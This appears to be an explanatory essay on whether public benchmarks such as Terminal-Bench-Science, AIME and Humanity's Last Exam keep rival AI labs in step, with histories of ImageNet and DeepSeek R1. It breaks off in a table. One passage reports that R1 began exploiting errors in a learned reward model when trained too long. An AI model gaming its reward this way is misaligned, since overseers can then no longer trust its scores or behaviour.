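# Public benchmarks as shared targets for rival AI labs

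## What public benchmarks are and how they could keep rival labs in step

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Frontier labs, whose best models currently rank at or near the top, keep much of their research secret but publish scores on many of the same benchmarks, which cover tasks from olympiad mathematics to repairing software. These shared targets could lead rivals to gain the same skills at about the same time, and could also pull research towards the same methods.

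A recent test of scientific work illustrates the pattern. In August 2026 the team behind Terminal-Bench, which tests AI agents (models that carry out computer work over many steps), released Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 tasks from working scientists. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 30%, the most of the nine models the team tried. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* then reported 52.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, up from 24.7% for its predecessor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) dates Fable 5.1 to September 1. Two days later OpenAI released a new model, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported its score as 64.6%, up from 22.4% for the company's previous one. By November three companies were fairly close together in the comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, with 74.6% for Anthropic's newest model, 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 64.8% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

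Three rivals more than doubled the August record in about three months. The test probably did little to improve the two September models, because both appeared within weeks of its release and their developers had almost certainly done most of the training by then.

### How a score comes about, and who cares

In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 100 critical studies, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) define a benchmark as a task, a test dataset separate from the model's training data, and a metric that turns the model's outputs into a number. Their definition also includes a community of researchers, which typically chooses this combination as its shared way of comparing models.

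Researchers submitted 920 task proposals for Terminal-Bench-Science, and 70 passed review. Each task requires an output that a program can check, such as a simulation, a proof or a cleaned dataset. The model works in software that lets it run commands and edit files, and an automatic test then passes or fails the result. The team ran every model three times on each task, for 210 attempts per model, so Opus 5's 30% equals 63 successes.

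How close two labs appear depends a good deal on who runs the test and how they set it up. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science*, a page from a data company that supports the test, lists Fable 5.1 at 40% and GPT-6 Astra at 68.1%, a gap of 28 points. Anthropic reports 52.6% for Fable 5.1 and OpenAI reports 64.6% for GPT-6 Astra, a gap of 12 points.

That list is a leaderboard, a public ranking of models by benchmark score or, on some sites, by users' votes. The benchmarks a company features when it announces a model are its headline benchmarks. For instance, Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* cited first place on WebDev Arena, where users vote on web pages that models build. It also cited scores of 54.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 76.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software.

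Eriksson and colleagues found that benchmarks play a large part in marketing to customers and investors, and they cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to score well on one test, ARC-AGI. Reporters use the scores too. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2, Kahn (2025) reported in the *Fortune* article *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that the model had met or beaten human experts 70.9% of the time on OpenAI's own test of professional work, against 59.6% for Anthropic's best model and 53.3% for Google's. Engineers choosing an employer presumably read the same scores, though it is hard to say how much a high rank helps with hiring.

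### From a watched test to a rival's response

Benchmark steering is the hypothesis that public tests direct labs' efforts and so keep the labs in step. It holds only if several things happen in sequence.

One test among many has to become the one everybody watches. In *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025) estimated the influence of benchmarks in a registry of 248, using academic citations and developers' bookmarks on the code-sharing site GitHub. They then divided the credit for each benchmark among the institutions behind it. On a scale where 0 means equal shares and 1 means that a single holder has everything, the result was 0.89, so a few tests and institutions have most of the influence. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) gives ImageNet, for recognising objects in photographs, and GLUE, for understanding language,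 as earlier examples of common tasks and scoreboards that quickly focused a field's effort.

Labs then have to adopt the score as an internal goal. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench Science* (2026) credits Terminal-Bench with "defining what those labs measure and optimize for", referring to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Snorkel AI supports the project and has an interest in its importance, so the claim needs better evidence. Labs do have a plausible motive, though. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, writes that "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard", where hill-climbing means raising a score step by step. A respected public test gives a lab a target that it would otherwise have to work out for itself.

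Labs then build training data and practice tasks that resemble the test. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people in and around this business. Labs use the tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training makes the successful strategies more likely. A typical coding task gives the model a software project with a failing test suite, and the grader checks whether the tests pass afterwards. Barber and Denain compare such tasks to SWE-bench Verified. The model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always solves, so several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3%.

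Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, suggests in an interview with Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*) that practice tasks resemble the public tests because developers want good scores on release day and so "take inspiration from the evals" when they decide what a model should practise. He thought this happened inadvertently, and he offered it as a likely explanation for what he was seeing, not as something he had documented. A lab can also end up fitting its model to a test without building any practice tasks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how developers who repeatedly test new versions, and keep the settings that score best, let information about the benchmark leak into the model.

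Finally, a rival publishes a higher score, which shows the others what is reachable, and they respond. Google's release of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 illustrates both steps. According to Kahn, Google's researchers attributed part of the gain to pre-training, the early stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. That surprised people who had thought pre-training had little room left for improvement. Competitors now knew that more progress was possible, though not how to achieve it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and delayed several projects to put more staff and computing into ChatGPT, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December.

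GPT-5.2 was mostly not a direct reply, although it looks like one. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the company had been building it "for many months", and outside testers had used it for several weeks. Kahn takes this to mean that OpenAI had finished the model before the code red. A lab can redirect people and chips within days of a rival's launch, but the model it releases a month later is still largely the result of older decisions. If the lab is steering by the rival's score, the effect should show up in the models after that.

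### Four ways to be in step

Rival labs can be "in step" in several ways. Synchrony means that they reach the same score or milestone within a short time of each other, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind did at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Crowding means that more models and developers come close to the leader's overall performance.

A model's capability profile is its relative strengths and weaknesses, apart from its overall level. A capability monoculture exists when rival developers' models have nearly the same profile. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) make this distinction between profile and level in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, where they formally model leaderboard competition. Method convergence, the last of the four, means that rival labs adopt the same technical approach. It is the hardest to observe from outside. For example, when Kahn reported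 on GPT-5.2, OpenAI's vice president for training research declined to say which training methods had improved it.

An invented example shows how far these can come apart. Suppose that two labs release models a month apart.

| | Lab A, March | Lab B, April |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 80 | 80 |
| Repairing software | 90 | 50 |
| Laboratory science | 50 | 90 |
| Average | 73 | 73 |
| Main source of the gain | practice on graded tasks | better pre-training data |

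Both labs reach 80 in mathematics within a month of each other, which is synchrony. Their averages are equal, so if Lab B was 20 points behind a year ago, the top has become more crowded. But programmers would still prefer Lab A's model and chemists would prefer Lab B's, because the models have different profiles. The labs' methods also differ. A newspaper that reported only the mathematics score or only the average would make the two labs look evenly matched.

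Real tables show milder versions of this. In Anthropic's November comparison, GPT-6 Astra leads Gemini 4 Carbon by about 3 points on Terminal-Bench-Science and trails it by 12.5 on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows.

### When the score and the skill part ways

Judging synchrony, crowding or monoculture means relying on scores, and scores can mislead in three well-known ways.

A benchmark score is useful because it tends to go up with some underlying skill, but that link weakens once developers work on the score itself. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) traces to Goodhart's observation about monetary policy that statistical regularities tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. It also recounts Strathern's later and more familiar version, that a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.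 In his interview with Patel, Sutskever compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours with another who does well after 100. He and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career, and he thought current models were more like the first. If he is right, rivals could reach the same score together without having gained the same skill.

A benchmark is saturated when top models score so high that it no longer separates them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that tests meant to last for years can saturate within months. A saturated test makes models look closer in ability than they are. In OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra, six models from three companies score between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Five of those models also have scores on Terminal-Bench-Science, ranging from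 21.4% to 64.6%.

Contamination means that benchmark questions or answers were in a model's training data. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 case in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems that had appeared on a programming contest site before September 5, 2021, but none of the later ones. OpenAI had a similar worry about ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, but 39% on a new version built from flaws of the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, so the drop doesn't measure contamination alone. Labs also collect much of their training text from the same public web, so one leaked test could raise several rivals' scores at once.

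### Other reasons for labs to move together

Even genuine, simultaneous gains in skill need not come from benchmarks. Labs train on chips from a handful of makers, so a new generation of hardware reaches several of them at about the same time. They also buy practice tasks from the same sellers. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the AI industry, counted more than 35 companies in this trade, and Barber and Denain heard from two founders that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. That is a strong reason to accept tasks that a competitor can buy too. (Shared suppliers and benchmark steering can overlap, since a seller may well model its tasks on a famous test.)

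Methods also spread between labs. Barber and Denain trace the current wave of reinforcement learning to OpenAI's o1, which was trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, and other labs followed. Researchers change employers and take what they know with them. Some developers use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic has complained of distillers using thousands of fake accounts.

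Rival labs also compete for the same customers. Kahn describes coding as one of the most competitive business uses of AI, with OpenAI trying to win companies back from Anthropic. Both would have worked on coding to win those customers even if nobody had published a coding benchmark.

The last rival explanation is general ability, since a model that reasons better may do better at nearly everything. Consistent with this, GPT-6 Astra beat its predecessor on all six coding measures in OpenAI's table. But the gains ranged from 1.4 to 21.2 points, so something more specific may also have contributed, whether deliberate emphasis or just differences between the tests.

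### What would count as evidence of steering

The most obvious check is timing. If a test steers labs, the skill it measures should improve faster than before once the test becomes prominent and labs have had time to train new models. A rising score alone is not enough evidence, because designers choose tasks that current models fail, and almost any better model will score higher on such a test, even if its developer has never looked at it. The Terminal-Bench team, for example, wanted the best models to solve only 10 to 20% of its science tasks at release, and it calibrated the first version against Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The starting date can also be unclear. Snorkel AI was publicly inviting scientists to contribute tasks in May, three months before the release.

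A second kind of evidence compares skills. If benchmarks steer labs' work, skills covered by prominent tests should improve more than equally hard skills that no prominent test covers, whereas better chips or greater general ability should improve both. Customer demand could produce the same pattern, since coding, for example, attracts both buyers and benchmarks. A fair comparison therefore needs a skill that no prominent test covers but that businesses would pay for just as readily, and someone must have measured it privately throughout.

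The third kind compares labs that try to score well on a test with labs that ignore it. The two groups should progress differently on the skill it measures, even with similar chips and staff. This would come closest to showing cause and effect, because all the labs work in the same period and can read the same papers. But labs that ignore a test are rare, and one that ignores a famous coding test may do so because it has no coding product to sell.

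## Which benchmarks eleven AI companies reported in 2025

Public benchmarks can keep rival labs moving in the same direction only if the labs aim at the same ones. For *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded all 231 benchmarks that 11 developers included in their announcements of 139 model releases in 2025. Most of the benchmarks appeared in only one developer's announcements, though a small number appeared in those of most developers.

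### How the study worked

Seven of the developers are Western (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). Baack and colleagues chose the companies by their models' standing on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, and in Stanford University's AI Index. They copied the benchmarks by hand from press releases and company blogs, but left out research papers and model cards, the technical documents that accompany a release.

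Those documents often have room for more scores than an announcement does, so the study may make developers' choices look more different than they are. The study also covers models that generate images, audio or video, for which a mathematics score would make no sense. Both features lower the apparent share of the common tests.

### A small core and a long tail

AIME 2025 appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, more than any other test. (That percentage fits 44 out of 94 announcements, not 44 out of 139, presumably because Baack and colleagues counted different sizes of the same model once and dropped releases without scores.) AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students. It has 15 problems, each with a whole-number answer from 0 to 999. The organisers set two versions a year, so labs usually test on 30 problems, and each problem is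 worth 3.3 percentage points.

GPQA Diamond was the second most popular overall. Experts wrote its multiple-choice science questions to be hard even for a non-expert with a search engine. Chemistry makes up 47% of the questions, physics 43% and biology 10%. LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, was third.

To rank the tests, Baack and colleagues used the geometric mean of two counts:

popularity = √(number of developers citing the test × number of releases citing it)

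Suppose one company cites test A in 36 releases and no other company uses it, while nine companies cite test B in a total of 16 releases. Test A scores √(1 × 36) = 6 and test B scores √(9 × 16) = 12. A simple count of releases would put A far ahead. The formula reduces the advantage of companies that release many models but doesn't remove it, because doubling the number of releases that cite a test still raises its score by 41%.

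Use drops quickly below the most cited benchmarks. The tenth most cited benchmark appeared in 24.5% of the announcements and the fifteenth in 16.0%. Of all the benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were each cited by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release.

These last two percentages are the study's best-known result, but an obscure test counts as much as AIME in them. The study's breakdown also implies that each of 17 benchmarks was cited by at least six of the 11 developers. About three quarters of the announcements included at least one of the five leading tests of general knowledge and reasoning. A customer comparing two particular models will often find few scores in common, but 17 widely cited tests give labs plenty of shared targets.

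The core also differs somewhat between countries. The table gives each test's popularity rank within each group of developers or models.

| Benchmark | Overall | Western developers | Chinese developers | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 2 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 3 | 6 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 4 | 7 | 2 | 16 | 2 |
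| MMMU (questions with images) | 6 | 2 | 30 | 2 | 11 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

AIME 2025 and SWE-bench Verified rank equally high among Western and Chinese developers, but MMMU ranks second in one group and thirtieth in the other. Some of these differences may depend more on whether a model's weights are open than on where its developer is based. LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro lead among Chinese developers, but they also lead among open-weight models, which anyone can download, and rank far lower among closed ones.

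If headline benchmarks steer research, Western and Chinese labs should perform more similarly in mathematics than in answering questions about images. The study can't test this, because its dataset records which benchmarks each company cited but not how well its models scored.

### What the core rewards

Baack and colleagues label ten of the 15 most popular tests as mathematics. They report this as 41.7% because some tests have more than one label, and mathematics accounts for ten of the 24 labels. The percentage is not the share of all citations that went to mathematics tests.

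The label is also broad. Four of the ten contain only mathematics: AIME 2025, AIME 2024, MATH and HMMT 2025, from a student tournament run by Harvard and MIT. Humanity's Last Exam is 41% mathematics and MMLU-Pro 11%. GPQA Diamond also has the label, although the study lists its subjects as only chemistry, physics and biology. Three of the 15 tests cover coding, and none of the 231 benchmarks in the dataset addresses safety or bias.

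Even so, four pure mathematics tests in the top 15 is a lot. Mathematics suits a lab that wants to raise a score because a program can check a whole-number answer instantly, which makes AIME-style problems good for reinforcement learning.

During 2025 the emphasis began to move towards tasks for AI agents. All 12 strategic planning benchmarks and seven of the 13 tool-use benchmarks came out that year. The number of mathematics benchmarks in the dataset fell from 14 published in 2024 to eight published in 2025, and the number for coding fell from nine to seven. Some decline was likely in every category because tests published late in 2025 had little time to appear in that year's announcements, which makes the growth in agentic tests more striking. Baack and colleagues also found that announcements cited agentic skills more often as the year went on, and mathematics, coding and general reasoning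 less often.

A year later, Anthropic had dropped much of the 2025 core from its announcements. Its November 2026 table for Claude Fable 5.2 lists 14 tests, most of them agentic, and only Humanity's Last Exam was in the 2025 top 15. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has no score on seven of the 14, so rivals are still hard to compare. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, removed GPQA Diamond from its composite index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, because the benchmark was saturated.

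With such a turnover, benchmarks can only go on steering labs if new ones catch on quickly.

### How Humanity's Last Exam spread

Humanity's Last Exam caught on quickly. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced it on January 23, 2025, in a paper of the same name, as a set of 3,000 very hard questions from dozens of academic subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI ran the project. Scale AI counted nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions, who competed for $500,000 in prizes.

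The selection process guaranteed low scores at the start. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a question with an exact answer went forward only if several frontier models got it wrong, and about 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this stage. Human reviewers then chose the best. In April 2025 the organisers removed questions that had errors or were easy to look up, leaving 2,500. All the labs therefore started with low scores, which partly explains why their scores later rose together.

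OpenAI was using the exam in its publicity within three weeks. On February 12, Fortune (2025) reported that the company's new research agent had made gains on it, the largest in chemistry, humanities and social sciences, and mathematics. Frank Downing of the investment firm ARK Invest told the magazine that these gains could soon look tiny if later models improved on the exam as fast as earlier ones had on older academic tests. As with Terminal-Bench-Science, the exam was too new to have shaped the agent's training much. By the end of the year it was the ninth most popular benchmark in the study and the sixth among closed models.

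In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and found that published research directly contradicted the official answers to about 29% of them (±3.7 points). The Decoder reported in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* that the exam's expert reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully. Scale AI later did its own checks and found an error rate of 18%.

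Baack and colleagues conclude that criticism of a benchmark's quality has little effect on its popularity, noting that more than 60% of the exam's mentions in release announcements came after FutureHouse's report. This is weaker evidence than it seems. At a steady rate of mentions from the exam's launch to the end of December, around half would have come after the July report anyway, and a new test normally gains users over time. The criticism clearly didn't stop the exam's spread, but it may have slowed it.

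Companies also had a reasonable excuse to keep reporting scores on the exam. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up about 18% of it, so an error rate of 29% in those subjects affects roughly 5% of all questions. These errors hardly mattered while models were getting most of the exam wrong, but they matter more as scores rise.

Scores have risen a long way. The best model in Phan and colleagues' paper scored 8%, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Fable 5.2 could use tools and the early models had to answer unaided. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web summary of Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this model scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% when it could search the web and run code. (Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam, and marked an answer wrong if the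 model had evidently looked it up.) Scale Labs' own leaderboard offers a closer comparison, because models there only answer each question and state their confidence. Its top score is 54.8%, almost seven times the original 8%.

The leaderboard hints that labs may be neglecting calibration. Two models near the top have almost the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but their calibration errors are 20 and 51. Calibration error measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its real accuracy. The exam's creators asked readers to treat calibration as an important result too, yet Anthropic's table, for example, gives only accuracy. A single pair of models proves little, but this is the pattern one would expect if labs were steering their work toward the number they advertise.

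Several groups have since tried to repair the exam. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked and revised its questions for *HLE-Verified*. They work at Alibaba, many of them on its Qwen models, so one of the competitors considered the test worth fixing. The Center for AI Safety maintains HLE-Rolling, a version in which harder questions from a private reserve have replaced some of the easy ones.

The center and Scale AI also produced HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half knowledge. When Artificial Analysis tested models on it without tools in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%, GPT-6 Astra 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 60%. Artificial Analysis warns against comparing these results with its scores on the original exam, because 272 of the HLE-Diamond questions include images and it uses only text questions from the original.

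Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning half of HLE-Diamond, but Opus 5.5 led 58% to 50% on the knowledge half.

### Marketing, steering or both

Baack and colleagues think that headline benchmarks now serve less as measuring tools than as "flexible narrative devices" that companies use to tell a story of progress. Only 53.7% of the announcements that cited LiveCodeBench presented it as a coding test. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes called it a test of reasoning, and xAI changed its label for the test from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Thirty-six of the benchmarks came wholly or partly from a company that used them on its own models, and OpenAI cited ten of its own. Of the people who wrote benchmarks published in 2025, 49.3% worked in industry and 33.0% in academia.

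A company that can choose from 231 tests after seeing its results will naturally pick flattering ones. If so, an announcement mostly shows where a model happened to do well, and it is unsurprising that many tests appear only once.

Marketing is a weaker explanation for the core benchmarks. A company can relabel LiveCodeBench, but it can't change the questions, so a higher score requires the same improvement whatever the label. Companies may also be less free to leave out a test that most rivals report, because the omission could look like an admission of weakness. Baack and colleagues themselves say benchmarks put social pressure on developers to conform.

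If a good AIME score helps sell a model, its developer has a commercial motive to train for AIME. Checking progress is also easy, and Eriksson and colleagues note that developers may run benchmarks regularly while building a model to see how it is doing. A dozen or so common tests, run every week, could influence a lab's decisions far more than the other two hundred combined.

Announcements don't reveal whether labs actually treat these benchmarks as targets. Baack and colleagues say that companies probably use more benchmarks internally than they publish. A lab might guide its work with private tests and report AIME only because customers expect it. It might also spend months working on a public test, do badly, and never mention it.

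## ImageNet in 2012 and reasoning models in 2024

On two occasions, rival developers changed how they built their systems soon after a jump in scores on a closely watched test. They adopted deep neural networks after the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest, and reinforcement learning that trains a model to reason at length after 2024 results on AIME, a high-school mathematics exam. Enough technical detail is public to follow both changes.

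### The ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly contest that ImageNet's creators ran on part of the collection, starting in 2010. Every team received the same training set of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Their programs then labelled a separate set of photographs whose correct labels the organisers kept secret. A program could name five categories for each photograph, and its "top-5 error" was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. Afterwards the organisers invited teams to explain their methods at a workshop.

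The winners of the first two contests used features that people had designed, such as the directions of edges in small patches of an image. A fairly simple classifier then learned which features went with which category. The winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever (later OpenAI's chief scientist) and Geoffrey Hinton, all at the University of Toronto, entered the ImageNet competition with a deep neural network now called AlexNet. A deep network has many layers of simple units, each layer combining the outputs of the previous one, and it learns its own features from the raw pixels. AlexNet won with an error rate of 16.4%. The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner.

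Every team had the same training images, so rivals could tell that the improvement came from the method. The Toronto team also submitted a version trained on additional ImageNet photographs, which had an error of 15.3%. The extra data lowered the error by about 1 percentage point, while the version without it beat the runner-up by almost 10.

At the 2010–2011 pace, an improvement of this size would have taken about four years. That pace is a weak baseline because it rests on two contests, but AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the jump at no more than ten years of earlier progress. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, point out that AlexNet was nearly identical in structure to LeNet, a network from 1989. It differed mainly in its size, with 60 million adjustable parameters to LeNet's 10,000, and in its use of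 graphics chips (GPUs), which made training such a large network practical.

### How quickly the other teams switched

Most of the field changed methods within a year.

| Year | Teams | Winning top-5 error | Use of deep neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 4 | 25.8% | None among the leading entries |
| 2012 | 6 | 16.4% | The winner; the runner-up used hand-designed features |
| 2013 | 24 | 11.7% | The "vast majority" of entries |
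| 2014 | 36 | 6.7% | Almost all teams |

The descriptions for 2013 and 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, who give no exact count. The results they report show how fast other teams caught up. In 2013, nine of the 18 teams in image classification beat AlexNet's error rate of 16.4%. Oxford's Visual Geometry Group used hand-designed features in 2012 and had an error rate of 27.0%. In 2014 it entered neural networks with up to 19 layers, reached 7.3% and came second to Google.

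*Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) counts 4 entrants using GPUs in 2012 and 110 in 2014. These figures must refer to entries rather than teams, since 36 teams submitted 123 entries in 2014. GPU use is only a rough guide to method, because a University of Amsterdam team had already used a GPU in 2011 to train an older kind of classifier.

The switch to deep networks was slower in object detection, a separate event in which programs had to find and outline every object in a photograph. A team from Amsterdam won it in 2013 with a system that still relied mainly on hand-designed colour features and used a neural network only to adjust the scores. AlexNet had shown that deep networks were better at naming objects, but much less about how to find all of them.

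In 2015 the winning network's error rate was 3.57%, below the roughly 5% of a trained human. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) recounts that the organisers retired the classification event after 2017, when the winning error rate was 2.25%.

### Did benchmarking favour one method?

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks had prepared the field for a "monoculture", by which they mean a convergence in methods, not in capabilities.

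Their account starts in the 1980s, when the US military's research agency, DARPA, wanted measurable returns from speech recognition research. A programme manager, Allen Sears, proposed a contest in which systems would transcribe recordings that were new to them. The most accurate system would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical system from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon University, which surprised everybody involved. Five more teams joined the following year, and the statistical approach, which linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering", won easily. Years of argument had not settled which approach was better.

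According to Koch and Peterson, the drawback was that accuracy came to matter more than anything else. Machine-learning papers had once commonly plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which favoured methods that learned from little data. Tables that gave only accuracy largely replaced those plots. Once a good publication required a record score, the safest choice for a researcher was to take the current best method and improve it slightly. They estimate that publications on deep learning grew very rapidly from 2013, while publications on other methods stayed flat. Researchers kept working on the other methods, but those methods made up a shrinking share of the field's publications.

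The obvious reply is that deep learning spread because it worked better. Yann LeCun, who designed LeNet, made this argument in 2017 after two prize-winning researchers had compared deep learning to alchemy. In LeCun's view, anyone who ignored methods that "empirically work better" because those methods lacked a theory was like someone looking for lost keys under a street light.

Koch and Peterson's own history supports LeCun a good deal. They say other methods could not make as much use of GPUs or larger datasets, and they mention similar trends on other image datasets and in language processing. Benchmarks had also been central to machine learning for some 25 years before AlexNet, and decision trees, Bayesian models and support vector machines were each popular for a time during that period, so benchmarks alone evidently don't produce a monoculture. Koch and Peterson accept this, and also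 blame cheap computing power, huge datasets and the technology companies that owned both. A senior Apple scientist told them that adding data and computation was the path of least resistance, because it guaranteed at least some improvement on the benchmarks.

Still, whether a method "works better" depends on how it is scored. ImageNet's organisers gave no credit for learning from few photographs, using little electricity or being easy to explain, and deep networks were weak on all three. A contest that rewarded these qualities might have kept the alternatives competitive for longer, but probably only until companies wanted the most accurate system and could pay for it.

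The same history can also be seen as a success. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the deep learning revolution as "a triumph for the benchmarking enterprise", and Koch and Peterson agree that the field made its fastest progress under this regime.

ImageNet probably brought the switch to deep learning forward rather than causing it. *Academic competitions* (2023) similarly describes the contest as "the catalyst and solid test bed" for deep learning in vision, not the source of the technical advances. A catalyst was useful because, as *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) explains, the mainstream had regarded deep networks as computationally impractical and theoretically inelegant. A 10-point win was hard to dismiss when leading developers of the older methods had entered the same contest and lost.

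### How a model learns to reason

OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024. Before it answers, o1 writes a long "chain of thought" in which it can break a problem into steps, identify mistakes and try another approach. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes this behavior to large-scale reinforcement learning, but does not explain how to reproduce the training. OpenAI also hid the raw chains of thought from users, and listed competitive advantage among its reasons.

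The Chinese company DeepSeek published a fuller account four months later. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe an experimental model called R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone:

1. The model receives a problem with a known answer and writes 16 separate attempts, each with its reasoning and a final answer.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. (The model also earns a reward for laying out its response properly.)
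3. The training algorithm works out how much better or worse each attempt was than the rest of its group.
4. It adjusts the model so that reasoning like that in the better attempts becomes more likely, and reasoning like that in the worse ones less likely.
5. The process repeats with new problems, 32 at a time, for 10,400 rounds.

The third step uses a simple formula:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

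Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. Ignoring the reward for layout, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, which is why labs want practice tasks that a model solves only some of the time.

Nobody shows the model how to reason. Attempts in which it happens to check a calculation or start again presumably reach the right answer more often, so training makes those behaviours more common. R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer, and it suddenly began to use "wait" much more often while reconsidering its work. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Memorised answers probably explain little of this gain, because the model had already been trained on its web data when it scored 15.6%.

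### What DeepSeek rewarded and what it measured

Guo and colleagues used AIME 2024 to chart R1-Zero's progress, but they did not use the AIME score itself as the reward. They trained the finished model, R1, on 26,000 mathematics questions, including competition problems that ranged from regional contests to international Olympiads.

The rest of the training set included 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bugs from real software projects and 22,000 multiple-choice science questions. The full set has close counterparts to AIME, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, the three most popular benchmarks of 2025 in Baack and colleagues' count. DeepSeek may have chosen its practice problems with those tests in mind, but the resemblance may also have arisen because training and testing on this scale both need answers that a program can mark.

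Guo and colleagues excluded mathematical proofs from the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 because it is hard to check automatically whether a proof is correct. They also did relatively little reinforcement learning on software engineering, where running the tests took too long, and R1 improved less there.

For qualities such as helpfulness, DeepSeek trained a second model to predict which answers people would prefer and used its ratings as the reward. It used these ratings for only the last 400 of 1,700 rounds in R1's final stage, because with longer training R1 began to exploit errors in them, which is much harder to do when a program scores answers by comparing two numbers.

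DeepSeek had goals beyond raising its AIME score. R1-Zero's text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so the company trained the next version on readable examples. That version followed instructions much better, but its AIME score fell from 77.9% to 59.0%, and later training stages had to recover the loss. The last stage raised the AIME score by less than 2 points, but it raised the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests general chat, from 62.1% to 87.6%.

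### From o1 to its rivals

DeepSeek released a preview of its first reasoning model on November 20, 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Alibaba, Google and Moonshot AI released their first reasoning models between November 2024 and January 2025, and xAI and Anthropic followed in February. The table gives AIME 2024 scores for the four companies whose results are reasonably comparable.

| Date of announcement | Model | One attempt per problem | Several attempts combined |
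|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% (most common of 64 answers) |
| September 2024 | OpenAI o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% (most common of 64 answers) |
| November 2024 | DeepSeek R1-Lite-Preview | "o1-preview-level" | – |
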